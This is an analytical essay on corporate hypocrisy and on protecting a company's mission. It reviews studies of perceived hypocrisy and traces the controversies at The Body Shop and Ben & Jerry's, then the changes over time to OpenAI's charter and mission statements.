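These studies were about individuals who criticised other people, so their results may not apply to companies. Christensen et al., in *Timely Hypocrisy*, point out that hypocrisy used to mean doing what one condemns in others, but now means almost any gap between an organisation's words and its deeds. An oil company that advertises its solar panels is a hypocrite only in the newer sense. A lab whose founders left a competitor because they thought it careless comes closer to the older sense, since the reason they give for starting the lab is also a criticism of that competitor.

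The results on honest hypocrites suggest that such a lab could protect itself by admitting that it is helping to build a technology it considers dangerous, and explaining why. But the admission would have to cover the conduct in question. If a lab admits to taking part in a race but then quietly cuts its testing from a month to four days, its admission doesn't cover the cut.

Being frank can also damage a reputation. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants on people who openly said that it is sometimes acceptable to lie. Even though their conduct matched their words, they could be judged more harshly than hypocrites who took an absolute stand against lying. The hypocrites may do better because they still support the rule, whereas someone who says lying is sometimes fine has rejected it. A lab may face the same choice when it writes its policies.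 An absolute promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous would probably win more admiration than a promise to stop only if competitors do too, even if the conditional promise is the only one the lab can keep.

*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of corporate hypocrisy. It is results-based when news reports show that a company did not achieve what it claimed, and motive-based when they suggest that it had an ulterior motive. Across six studies, both kinds led people to accuse the company on social media, and perceived hypocrisy was associated with moral outrage, boycotts and less interest in working there. More credible companies were more vulnerable to this backlash.

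That finding makes a critic's work easier. Proving a motive may take millions of internal documents, as it did with Philip Morris, but outsiders can sometimes establish an outcome from public records. If either is enough to make people angry, critics can damage a company's reputation without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

### From invented brands to AI labs

None of the companies in these experiments developed AI. Researchers often invent companies so that participants have no earlier opinion of them, but AI labs have been in the news for years. The students in the Mayetta experiment formed their view from one article, while someone judging OpenAI or Anthropic may have read hundreds, used the products and taken a side. The experiments with Exxon and the two outdoor brands give some reason to think the findings still apply, because real names produced much the same pattern as invented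 ones, although the researchers made up the good deeds or the scandals.

The participants are a larger problem. Yoon and colleagues used undergraduates who received course credit. So did Groza and colleagues, who said this made their results harder to generalise. Baghi and Antonetti's students recruited participants, most of them under 35, through their own networks. Much of a lab's reputation depends on regulators, large investors and AI researchers, who have more time to look at the evidence and more to gain or lose from their conclusions. They may care less about whether a company was sincere and more about whether its tests work.

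Most of the good works in these experiments were also separate from the business. A food company can stop donating to an environmental charity and still sell the same food, but a mission-founded lab's concern for safety is supposed to shape the product itself. Its safety research could make its own models less dangerous, whereas a cigarette maker's gift to a cancer charity does not make cigarettes less harmful. People may therefore be less suspicious of the research than of the gift, if they believe that the research changes what the lab sells. Otherwise, Yoon and colleagues' results might suggest that the two will look equally suspicious, because both address a harm that the company helps to create.

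The direction of these results seems more trustworthy than their size. Data on newspaper coverage and sales support the finding that a reputation for responsibility can badly hurt a company when its conduct falls short. The finding that companies get extra credit for acting early depends more on what people wrote just after reading a short article.

The experiments also made the misconduct easy to recognise, because participants read an article that identified irresponsible behaviour and did not have to decide whether the company had broken its word. People often disagree about whether an AI lab has broken its word. Someone who thinks a shorter safety test is safe enough will see no hypocrisy in it, and a lab that moves away from its commitments gradually may never do one thing that a newspaper could report as a contradiction.

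## The Body Shop: an ethical brand investigated

The Body Shop resembles the companies in these experiments that claimed good values early and later had to defend them. Anita Roddick opened the first shop in Brighton, England, in March 1976. Purkayastha and Fernando (2007) report in *The Body Shop* that she sold about 15 lines of cosmetics in urine sample bottles, the cheapest containers she could get. Customers got 15% off for bringing a container back to refill, and the shop windows advertised local charities. The company grew by selling franchises. It went public in 1984, and its value peaked at £700 million in 1991.

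The Body Shop's 1980 mission statement said the company "will be the most honest cosmetics company in the world", according to McSpotlight's *What's Wrong with the Body Shop?*, a hostile campaigners' leaflet. The company also said that it opposed testing cosmetics on animals, based its products on natural ingredients and gave to charity. It said it paid poor communities fair prices for some of its supplies under a programme called Trade Not Aid.

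Roddick accused cosmetics firms of exploiting women and called investment bankers "bloodsucking dinosaurs", according to the trade journalist Paul Holmes, who wrote about the affair in 1995. The Christian Science Monitor's *Socially Responsible Firms* reported that the business magazine Inc. had put her on its cover in June 1990 with the words "This Woman has Changed Business Forever".

### Entine's charges

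On 1 September 1994, Business Ethics, a small American magazine, published "Shattered Image" by Jon Entine, a former ABC News producer who had spent much of a year investigating The Body Shop. The company replied that ten of his 22 quoted sources were unhappy former employees or franchisees, competitors or failed bidders for its business, and that four more denied their quotations or had been quoted out of context. People with a grievance can still be right, and former staff often know the most about a company, but their claims need support from other sources.

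Some support came from Franklin Research & Development, a Boston investment firm that chose shares on both ethical and financial grounds. Its staff spent months checking the charges and published the results two weeks after Entine's article. Bavaria, Becker and Billenness (1994) acknowledged in *Body Shop Scrutinized* that Entine had given them much of their early information. They had rated the company very highly in 1991, so they had some reason both to be lenient and to feel misled.

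**The shop's origins.** Entine alleged that Roddick had copied the name and concept from a Body Shop that Jane Saunders and Peggy Short opened near San Francisco in 1970. According to *Body Shop ter discussie*, a list of charges and replies in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, the company answered that both women denied accusing Roddick of this and that it had paid them $3.5 million for the name. In a later dossier, *A Social and Environmental Audit of The Body Shop* (1996), Entine wrote that the sale bound the women to silence and that they made their denial before seeing Roddick's early brochures. He also reported that the Californian catalogue offered "bottles 20¢ or bring your own" and Roddick's offered "bottles 12p or bring your own". If he quoted them accurately, the similarity is probably not a coincidence. Purkayastha and Fernando also wrote that a visit to the Californian shop inspired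 the Roddicks.

Entine also alleged that Roddick made up stories about where her products came from, including that Hawaiian natives had inspired a cocoa butter and that the London Marathon had requested a foot lotion. The Los Angeles Times' *Article Accuses Retailer of Ethical Lapses* named his witnesses as Mark Constantine, Roddick's first business partner, and Janis Raven, a publicist. The company called Entine's article "recycled rubbish".

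Constantine's taped remarks, which Entine printed in the dossier, support the charge less directly than Entine's summary of them does. Constantine declined to discuss some of the stories, but said that he had kept quiet when Roddick told them and that he knew she had not got an idea while wandering in Polynesia. He went on to run Lush, a rival cosmetics company, which is another reason for caution.

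The article described old formulas full of petrochemicals. The Body Shop told De Tijd that it had never claimed its products were entirely natural. Bavaria and colleagues found that the company had called them "natural" in its early years and later changed this to "naturally-based". As late as 1992, though, Roddick told an interviewer that the company used foodstuffs rather than chemical formulas.

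A company manager defended the term "naturally-based" by pointing out that the main ingredient of many products was water. Bavaria and colleagues replied that almost any shampoo would count as naturally-based by that standard, and quoted the label of an aloe hair gel, which listed more than a dozen synthetic ingredients. They could not tell whether the company had meant to mislead anyone, but the labels support Entine's charge that customers had the wrong impression.

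**Fair trade.** Entine said that less than 1% of ingredients came through Trade Not Aid. The company would not give a percentage and said that figures did not reflect the time and effort its staff put in. It told Bavaria and colleagues that it had bought £1.2 million of goods through the programme in its 1994 financial year, double the year before. Richard Adams, who ran the consumer research group New Consumer, calculated that producers had received 0.165% of retail sales in 1993. That measure makes the programme look especially small, because retail prices also cover rent, wages and the franchisees' profits. But the company itself admitted that the share was small, in a flyer that had the headline "How We Do Business: DIRECT TRADING" and the admission in much smaller print.

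In its best-known project, the company bought Brazil nut oil from the Kayapo people of the Amazon. It promoted the nut harvest as an alternative to cutting down the forest. The anthropologist Terence Turner told Bavaria and colleagues that the Kayapo still made most of their money by selling logging and mining rights, and that the project was mainly publicity. Another anthropologist, Darrell Posey, thought it unfair to expect one project to hold off the loggers. Everyone agreed that the Kayapo wanted the company to stay. The project seems to have helped them somewhat, though the company overstated its benefits.

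**Animal testing.** The Body Shop at first used the slogan "Not Tested on Animals". In 1989 a German court found such claims misleading because all cosmetics companies used ingredients that somebody had tested on animals. The company changed the slogan to "Against Animal Testing". It later required suppliers to confirm that they had not tested an ingredient on animals in the previous five years. Entine called the policy "a complete sham" in Animal People's *Body Shop animal testing policy alleged “a sham”*.

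The company had already won $425,000 in a libel case against the British broadcaster Channel Four, which had made similar accusations. English libel law favoured the party bringing the case, so the verdict is weaker evidence for the company than it might appear. The company later refused any ingredient that a supplier had tested on animals for cosmetic purposes after 1990, and animal welfare groups gave it awards in 2005 and 2006. "Sham" therefore seems too strong for a policy that set real limits on suppliers, although the original slogan was misleading.

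**Charity.** Entine found no record of charitable gifts in the company's first 11 years, and reported that later gifts came to less than 1.5% of pre-tax profits. He relied on the Charity Commission, which regulates charities and might have no record of a company's small local gifts. Bavaria and colleagues put giving at 0.89% of pre-tax profits in the year to February 1993 and nearly 3% a year later, compared with an American average of 1.9% and 7.5% at Ben & Jerry's. Entine was right about the earlier years, but the company had increased its giving before he published.

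Some franchisees said The Body Shop had misled them about likely profits and made it hard to return spoiled stock. The company dismissed a US Federal Trade Commission investigation as a routine response to one complaint, but Bavaria and colleagues found that the agency had opened only 78 such investigations from more than 1,360 complaints between 1989 and 1992. The president of the American Franchisee Association, who had heard from about 10 of the company's 58 franchisees, thought The Body Shop treated its franchisees no better than most franchisors did. That criticism is more serious for a company that advertised its principles than it would be for an ordinary one.

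**Leaks and product quality.** Entine's least important charge, and one of the most widely reported, was that a warehouse in New Jersey had leaked shampoo and shower gel into the sewers. The company said it had reported the leaks, in so far as it needed to, because New Jersey "smelled very nice" that day. Bavaria and colleagues counted at least 62 gallons in three leaks, and found that local officials had apparently noticed them first and traced them to the company. They considered the amounts trivial beside an environmental record they called "impressive". They took product quality more seriously, since the company had sold 151 bottles of contaminated banana shampoo in 1993 and federal inspectors had found seven irregularities at its new American plant. The inspectors issued no notice of violation, though most such inspections led to one.

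### Shares, lawyers and allies

Newspapers reported that Franklin had sold 50,000 shares because of the article. Bavaria and colleagues wrote that it sold 45,950, on 17 and 22 June, more than two months before publication. Franklin was worried about a competitor's expansion and expected a critical article to lower the price, but had not yet reached a view on The Body Shop's ethics. The sale is therefore weak evidence of whether Entine was right. The British press began covering the story when the Financial Times reported the sale on 19 August. The shares fell from almost 250 pence to a low of 205, then began to recover around the day the article appeared.

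The Body Shop fought back before most people could read the charges. Stevenson (1994) reported in *Body Shop's Green Image Is Attacked* that the company sent out a 32-page rebuttal and a six-page dossier on Entine. It had also threatened to sue Vanity Fair, which considered the article but rejected it. People at the magazine said the threat had not decided the matter. The company's lawyers also sent letters to Business Ethics.

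The company's complaints about Entine had some basis. His agent was asking £7,000 for the British rights to the article, according to The Independent's *Body Shop goes on the offensive against Entine*, so he stood to gain from a scandal. He was also criticising more than one company. According to a summary kept by IRE (1994), an association of investigative reporters, the article suggests that green consumerism is "baby boom agitprop".

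Influential allies defended Roddick. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader said Entine had "inclinations towards fiction", and Ben Cohen of Ben & Jerry's resigned from the magazine's advisory board in protest. The director of Friends of the Earth in Britain also supported the company. Soon afterwards, The Body Shop announced that half-year profits had risen from $15.8 million to $19.3 million, although American sales were flat. Most of the sales in that half-year came before the article, so the results cannot show how customers reacted to it.

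### Hanson's evaluation and the social audit

In late October 1994 the company announced that it had hired Kirk Hanson, a business ethics professor at Stanford University, to evaluate its social performance. Hanson said the company had approached him before the scandal and promised him independence and access to all its records. He had ties to both sides, because the company was paying him and he sat on the advisory board of Business Ethics.

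Hanson's report supported Entine on fair trade. "In this area more than any other", he wrote, the company's performance "lags behind what has been implied by its past promotions". He also found that the company was behind a small group of companies with systems for protecting human rights at their suppliers. McSpotlight used these passages in a leaflet attacking the company and left out his favourable findings. Marquette University's *The Body Shop Scandal*, a reading list, notes that a later independent review suggested some of Entine's claims "may have been inflated".

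The company put Hanson's assessment on its own website, as The Body Shop's *Think Act Change* shows. It was less open about a 1995 study of the Kayapo project, which it had also commissioned. McSpotlight reported that the researchers accused the company of suppressing their work and thought the Kayapo had not received enough for the use of their image.

A separate social audit followed in January 1996. The New Economics Foundation, a green think tank, checked the results of a consultation with about 5,000 people, including staff, customers, suppliers and franchisees. *Stake-out at the Body Shop* (Nicholson-Lord, 1996) reports that two-fifths of British franchisees and nearly two-thirds of American ones were dissatisfied with communications from head office, but that an overwhelming majority thought the company's campaigns were honest and effective. Nicholson-Lord concluded that the company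 was trying hard to live up to its mission and mostly succeeding. The franchisees' complaints are stronger evidence than their trust in the campaigns, because they deal with head office directly but have no special knowledge of what happens in the Amazon.

### What Roddick's conviction did

Roddick's evident belief in her causes probably delayed scrutiny. Franklin gave The Body Shop its highest social ratings in 1991, and three years later Franklin's staff admitted that they should check companies' claims more carefully. Many customers had little desire to check the claims themselves. Ward (1994) wrote in *You must be green*, "We want to believe Body Shop is green and responsible".

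The company's lawyers may have delayed scrutiny as well. Entine reported that in 1991 the Mail on Sunday dropped an article about the shop's origins after receiving threatening letters, and that a business magazine had toned one down in 1986. It is hard to know how many editors admired Roddick and how many feared a lawsuit. But the German court and Channel Four had challenged the claims about animals before Entine's reporting.

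Roddick's strong beliefs made the story more newsworthy once it was out. Few foreign newspapers would have reported 62 gallons of spilled shampoo at an ordinary cosmetics firm. Holmes found that several writers thought Roddick had made the company a target by boasting about its record, and some people thought her self-righteousness had brought this on her. If the charges were true, she was a hypocrite in the older sense, because she had condemned the rest of her industry for deceiving customers.

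Her conviction may also have helped create the gap. Robert Triefus, who had run the company's public relations in the United States, told Holmes that Roddick and others liked to talk about everything they wanted to do, and people inferred that the company was doing more than it was. He did not believe anyone had deliberately tried to mislead. His explanation fits the fair trade programme well, since it was small but growing, but not the stories about product origins, because Roddick must have known whether she had found a recipe on her travels.

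The same certainty could explain why the company reacted so badly to questions. Gordon Roddick, Anita's husband and the company's chairman, said he found the suggestion that they lacked commitment to Trade Not Aid "personally most offensive". Adams had asked for purchasing figures, which a committed company could have given him, but the company refused and cited his links to Entine. Bavaria and colleagues were most concerned by the company's attacks on its critics, and thought most of the other problems "quite correctable".

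### The sale to L'Oréal and later owners

Anita Roddick stepped down as chief executive in 1998 and as co-chair in 2002. On 17 March 2006 the company agreed to a £652 million takeover by L'Oréal, the French cosmetics group, which brought the Roddicks £117 million. Roddick had criticised L'Oréal for years, and campaigners objected to its animal testing policy. The campaign group Naturewatch called a boycott, according to Ethical Consumer.

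Roddick argued that L'Oréal was paying for The Body Shop's ethics and was too intelligent to damage them, and that the sale would spread those values through a much larger business. L'Oréal promised to preserve the values and run The Body Shop as an independent unit. Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever had bought six years earlier, had protections for its mission written into the sale contract.

Three years into L'Oréal's ownership, The Body Shop published a values report without independent assurance, although outside reviewers had verified its reports in 2004 and 2005. Reuters Events' *Body Shop misses some opportunities to chart its progress effectively* praised the company's responsible sourcing but found that it was only beginning to develop a sustainability strategy. The Brazilian cosmetics company Natura bought the business in 2017 for €1 billion. Naturewatch continued its boycott because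 Natura would not answer questions about its own animal testing policy. Which?'s *Green brands* reported that the private equity firm Aurelius had agreed in November 2023 to buy The Body Shop.

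## Ben & Jerry's: a mission written into a sale contract

L'Oréal promised Anita Roddick that it would preserve The Body Shop's values. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, had asked for more than a promise when they sold their company to Unilever in 2000. The sale contract put a largely independent board in charge of the company's social mission, and that board later took Unilever to court twice.

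Cohen and Greenfield opened their first shop in a converted petrol station in Burlington, Vermont, in 1978, and soon used their products to make political points. One early ice cream, the Peace Pop, had a note on its wrapper calling for defence money to go to peace projects, as Birchall (2026) recounts in *'They ain't got no soul'*. In 1985 the board set up a charitable foundation and committed 7.5% of pre-tax profits to it.

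*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the company's share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak by 1999, which attracted buyers. Unilever offered $326 million for the company, which had yearly sales of $237 million (Unilever, 2000). Vermont law allowed directors of a public company to consider the community and the possible benefits of staying independent. The common claim that the law forced the directors to accept the offer is a "popular legend", according to *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012).

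The directors faced threats of shareholder lawsuits, and the founders had tried to put together their own bid, as McQuiston (2026) notes in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. Cohen and Greenfield said at the time that they would have preferred to remain independent. The sale therefore looks like a compromise in which they gave up ownership and tried to keep the mission.

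### What the board and the parent controlled

Unilever bought the company through its American subsidiary, Conopco. The contract, Conopco and Ben & Jerry's' *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000), created a board with 11 seats:

- seven for existing directors who wanted to stay and for people those directors chose
- two for people chosen by an outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane
- one for a person chosen by Unilever
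- one for the chief executive, whom Unilever appointed.

Fried and Reiter count nine independent seats under the company's later articles of incorporation. Directors served one-year terms, each group chose its own candidates, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever also agreed not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

| Matter | Who decided |
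|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block anything it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Choosing, paying and removing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| Yearly business plan | Unilever, if it could not agree with the board |
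| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

Unilever promised to maintain the company's living-wage policy and to keep the company in Vermont for at least five years. It also agreed to fund charitable gifts of at least $1.1 million a year for ten years. After that, it could stop funding them if it reasonably found the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work unacceptable. Directors had to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, which became important 25 years later.

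Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors quote him in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a joint court brief. According to the brief, the board stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. Fried and Reiter report that the directors sometimes considered suing in those years, but the two sides kept their disputes private.

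### The "all natural" label

The board's power over marketing did not prevent an inaccurate label. Ben & Jerry's had long sold its ice cream as "all natural". In 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, complained that some of the ice cream contained artificial flavourings, hydrogenated oils and other processed ingredients. It complained again in 2010, and the company agreed to remove the phrase.

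American food regulators had no formal definition of "natural", so managers could have used the phrase in good faith. The company also cared about ingredients in other ways, for example by opposing growth hormones in dairy cows. But the phrase would still have misled a customer trying to avoid hydrogenated oil. Outsiders could check the claim against the list of ingredients, as they could with The Body Shop's "naturally-based".

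### The decision to leave the West Bank

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing to sell in the settlements while he sold in Israel.

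In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the territories and not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The board could not control what the company said, even about a decision concerning the mission. It had not approved the sentence about staying in Israel, and it issued its own statement to NBC.

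Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor became involved. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to keep selling the ice cream throughout Israel and the territories. The independent directors sued that July and settled in December. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organisations chosen by Mittal and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers.

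Fried and Reiter argue that the board exceeded its mandate. The social priorities attached to the contract concerned sustainability, charity and ingredients, and the company's articles describe its mission as "nonpartisan". But the contract calls the list of priorities illustrative and allows the mission to evolve in ways consistent with its history. Before the sale, Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War. The contract therefore did not clearly settle whether the mission covered the West Bank, and people who sincerely supported the mission could disagree about it.

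Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, though many things affect the share price of such a large company. The second claim is stronger, because the ice cream stayed on sale in the territories, although the directors did win money for Palestinian farmers in the settlement. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to read the argument with some care.

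### Censorship claims and Greenfield's resignation

The directors sued again in November 2024. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation alleges that Unilever blocked a statement in December 2023 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if it went ahead. It says Unilever then blocked three more statements about Gaza within six months, and in January 2025 barred a post for the presidential inauguration because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring the company.

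In February 2024 Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, told Bloomberg Television that Unilever took no position on the war but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views", as Fortune (2024) reported. If the directors' account is true, this was misleading, because Unilever had already stopped them from giving their views on Gaza.

They also say that in the same month Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, to "fix your board" and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever. The directors said Unilever was punishing him for working with them, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily.

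Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years. In a letter that Cohen posted online, he wrote that Ben & Jerry's had spoken out freely for more than 20 years under Unilever and had now lost that independence (Fortune, 2025). He gave Unilever credit for the first two decades, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who had always regretted selling.

### Magnum's new rules for directors

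Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025, and the new Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, took over Ben & Jerry's. The former directors say Magnum had told investors that the special arrangements for Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service that counted years already served, and required directors to sign a new code of conduct.

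Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by 23 January 2026. The time limit disqualified Mittal and two others. A Magnum spokesperson told Birchall that the other three who left "chose to make themselves ineligible" by refusing to sign the code. The former directors say signing would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. The two directors who stayed had links to the parent company or to Unilever, still a large shareholder.

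Magnum argues that it did not remove anyone, because directors who become ineligible cannot be elected. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* lists the original grounds for ineligibility, which include publicly disparaging the parent company and breaching the merger agreement, but not length of service. Magnum's case therefore seems stronger for the code of conduct than for the time limit. Directors had agreed in 2000 to follow Unilever's code, though how much this helps Magnum depends on what the new code added. The time limit is a new ground for ineligibility, and a parent company that can add grounds can remove any director.

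Magnum calls the changes ordinary good governance and says it remains committed to the social mission. In a court filing, it accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. It also alleged she appointed friends to the board and channelled about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers said Unilever executives had earlier denounced these allegations as slander, and that Magnum was attacking her for supporting Palestinian rights. She is suing both companies for defamation.

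If the allegations are true, Magnum had good reason to want a new chair, but that would not explain why it needed rules affecting every independent director.

Magnum also cut the Foundation's funding after demanding term limits for its trustees and restrictions on their criticism of Magnum. The contract gave the company more discretion over this funding, because it made the money conditional on trustees not disparaging Ben & Jerry's, its products or its managers. The former directors say that a Unilever audit of the Foundation found no wrongdoing and that Unilever never gave them the report. In July 2026 the Foundation announced it would close by the end of the year, having given away more than $70 million over four decades. Magnum says it will fund another grant-making body.

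### Judge Castel's ruling

On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten counts and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement did not allow the independent directors or the Foundation to sue on the company's behalf. He also dropped Ben & Jerry's from the case and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. He did not decide whether Unilever had silenced anyone.

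According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), two surviving counts concern payments under the 2022 settlement, $2.5 million allegedly owed to Ben & Jerry's and the yearly $2 million for Canaan Fair Trade. The directors can pursue these on their own behalf and can also challenge the new eligibility rules. Castel decided only that the surviving claims had a legal basis to proceed, as Magnum stressed in a statement quoted in Mishra's *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (2026).

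Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In the latest known step in the case, Magnum filed counterclaims on 4 September accusing Mittal of breaching her duties to both companies.

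### Who could enforce the promise, and who could change the rules

Unilever made its promises to Ben & Jerry's and then became the company's owner. Magnum has argued that only the chief executive could sue on the company's behalf. The parent appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who would therefore have to sue his or her own employer. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority over parts of the business was "in tension" with the limits on the directors' power to sue.

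The negotiators in 2000 apparently foresaw some of this. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members would have the power to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. That report is compatible with Castel's ruling if only particular directors held this power. Either way, the power did not let the independent directors as a group defend the mission in court on the company's behalf.

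In December 2025 Magnum, the parent company, got around the rules about who sat on the board, which had seemed safer, by adding new conditions for serving to Ben & Jerry's bylaws. Unless the remaining claim succeeds, the ban on removing directors will have protected them only until that change.

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson and warn investors against guardians they cannot dismiss. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the power of the trust that guards its mission. But they class the directors of Ben & Jerry's as fully insulated from investors. Those directors had enough power to start an expensive dispute in 2021, but they could not keep their seats in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with full insulation.

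A stronger contract would have named someone outside the parent's control who could sue, and required that person's consent to any change in who may serve. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) goes further, proposing that courts recognise that a parent company owes duties to its subsidiary's mission. But such protection would make it harder for the owner to replace guardians who misbehaved, as Magnum says Mittal did.

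### Cohen's campaign against his own brand

Cohen has largely given up on using the courts to save the mission. He told Birchall that a much larger company with money for lawyers has the advantage in court, so "You need to play in the court of public opinion instead." Through his "Free Ben & Jerry's" campaign, he is calling on Magnum to sell the brand to investors who share its values. The campaign had collected more than 200,000 signatures by August 2026. A protester dressed as a Magnum ice cream interrupted the company's annual meeting in May to call for a boycott.

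A founder is an unusually effective accuser. Cohen helped negotiate the contract, and customers associate him with the brand because his name is on the tub. Magnum cannot easily call him an enemy, and a spokesperson described him as "a very skilled campaigner" while questioning what cause he was fighting for. But Cohen sold the company, so he has no special authority over how its mission should develop, and he has a personal interest in how people remember the sale.

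Magnum can also point to the brand's continuing activism. Ben & Jerry's says that under its new owner it has campaigned on voting rights, refugees and ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the test is whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company can keep supporting causes that do its owner little harm, so the statements that Magnum or Unilever blocked are better evidence than those they approved.

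So far, the campaign has done little visible damage to the business. Sales of Ben & Jerry's rose 9.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest growth among Magnum's four main brands. Customers may not have heard the accusations, may not believe them or may like the ice cream enough to buy it anyway. Some investors, led by NorthStar Asset Management and a Dutch sustainable-investment group, did write to Magnum to ask for separate financial figures for the brand and an explanation of how it would keep the board independent. NorthStar's Whitney Nguyen told Reuters that Magnum had dismantled the social mission, which for investors "is the brand equity".

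## OpenAI: from nonprofit charter to commercial company

Unlike Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who tried to protect their company's mission when they sold it, OpenAI's founders tried to protect theirs from the beginning by having no shareholders. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

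The founders thought that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. By the time AI reached human level, they also wanted there to be a leading lab that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They promised to share any patents with the world and encourage staff to publish their work. Donors including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

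An email from OpenAI's planning stage already argued for getting ahead of a competitor. It appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. The writer doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and proposed a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Anthropic's founders later made a similar argument for building a technology they considered dangerous.

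The announcement now on OpenAI's website expresses a wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was "as is possible safely", according to a copy published the same day by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and a quotation the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). It is unclear when "safely" was removed, and an editor may have been tidying an awkward sentence. But a company can edit its own founding documents, so anyone checking its promises needs copies kept by others.

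### The promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter stating that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

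OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to individual agreements, but suggested the promise would typically apply once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

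OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win was unusual for a company, but OpenAI left itself to judge whether the other project shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to success. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI would never have to help a competitor under this promise as long as it stayed ahead.

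The promise could become relevant soon. According to Not For Private Gain's open letter, Altman has said that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, so if Altman is right, some developer should come within the Charter's two-year window by about the end of 2026.

### Nine tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing. Gioino (2026) collected the wording from OpenAI's nine filings for 2016 to 2024 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Despite its title, the article lists six versions, which makes five changes.

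The first version of the mission statement closely followed the founding announcement. It added that OpenAI wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. By 2020 OpenAI had removed the sentence about sharing its plans. In 2021 it changed its mission to building general-purpose AI, and in 2022 it specified that this should be AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, reduced the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

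Only the filings for 2022 and 2023 contained the word "safely", not every previous filing as Gioino wrote, but the earlier ones all contained "safe". The latest filing is therefore the first without any mention of safety. It is also the first without the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. That omission has attracted less attention, but it may reflect the change in OpenAI more accurately, because the company was removing limits on investors' profits at the time.

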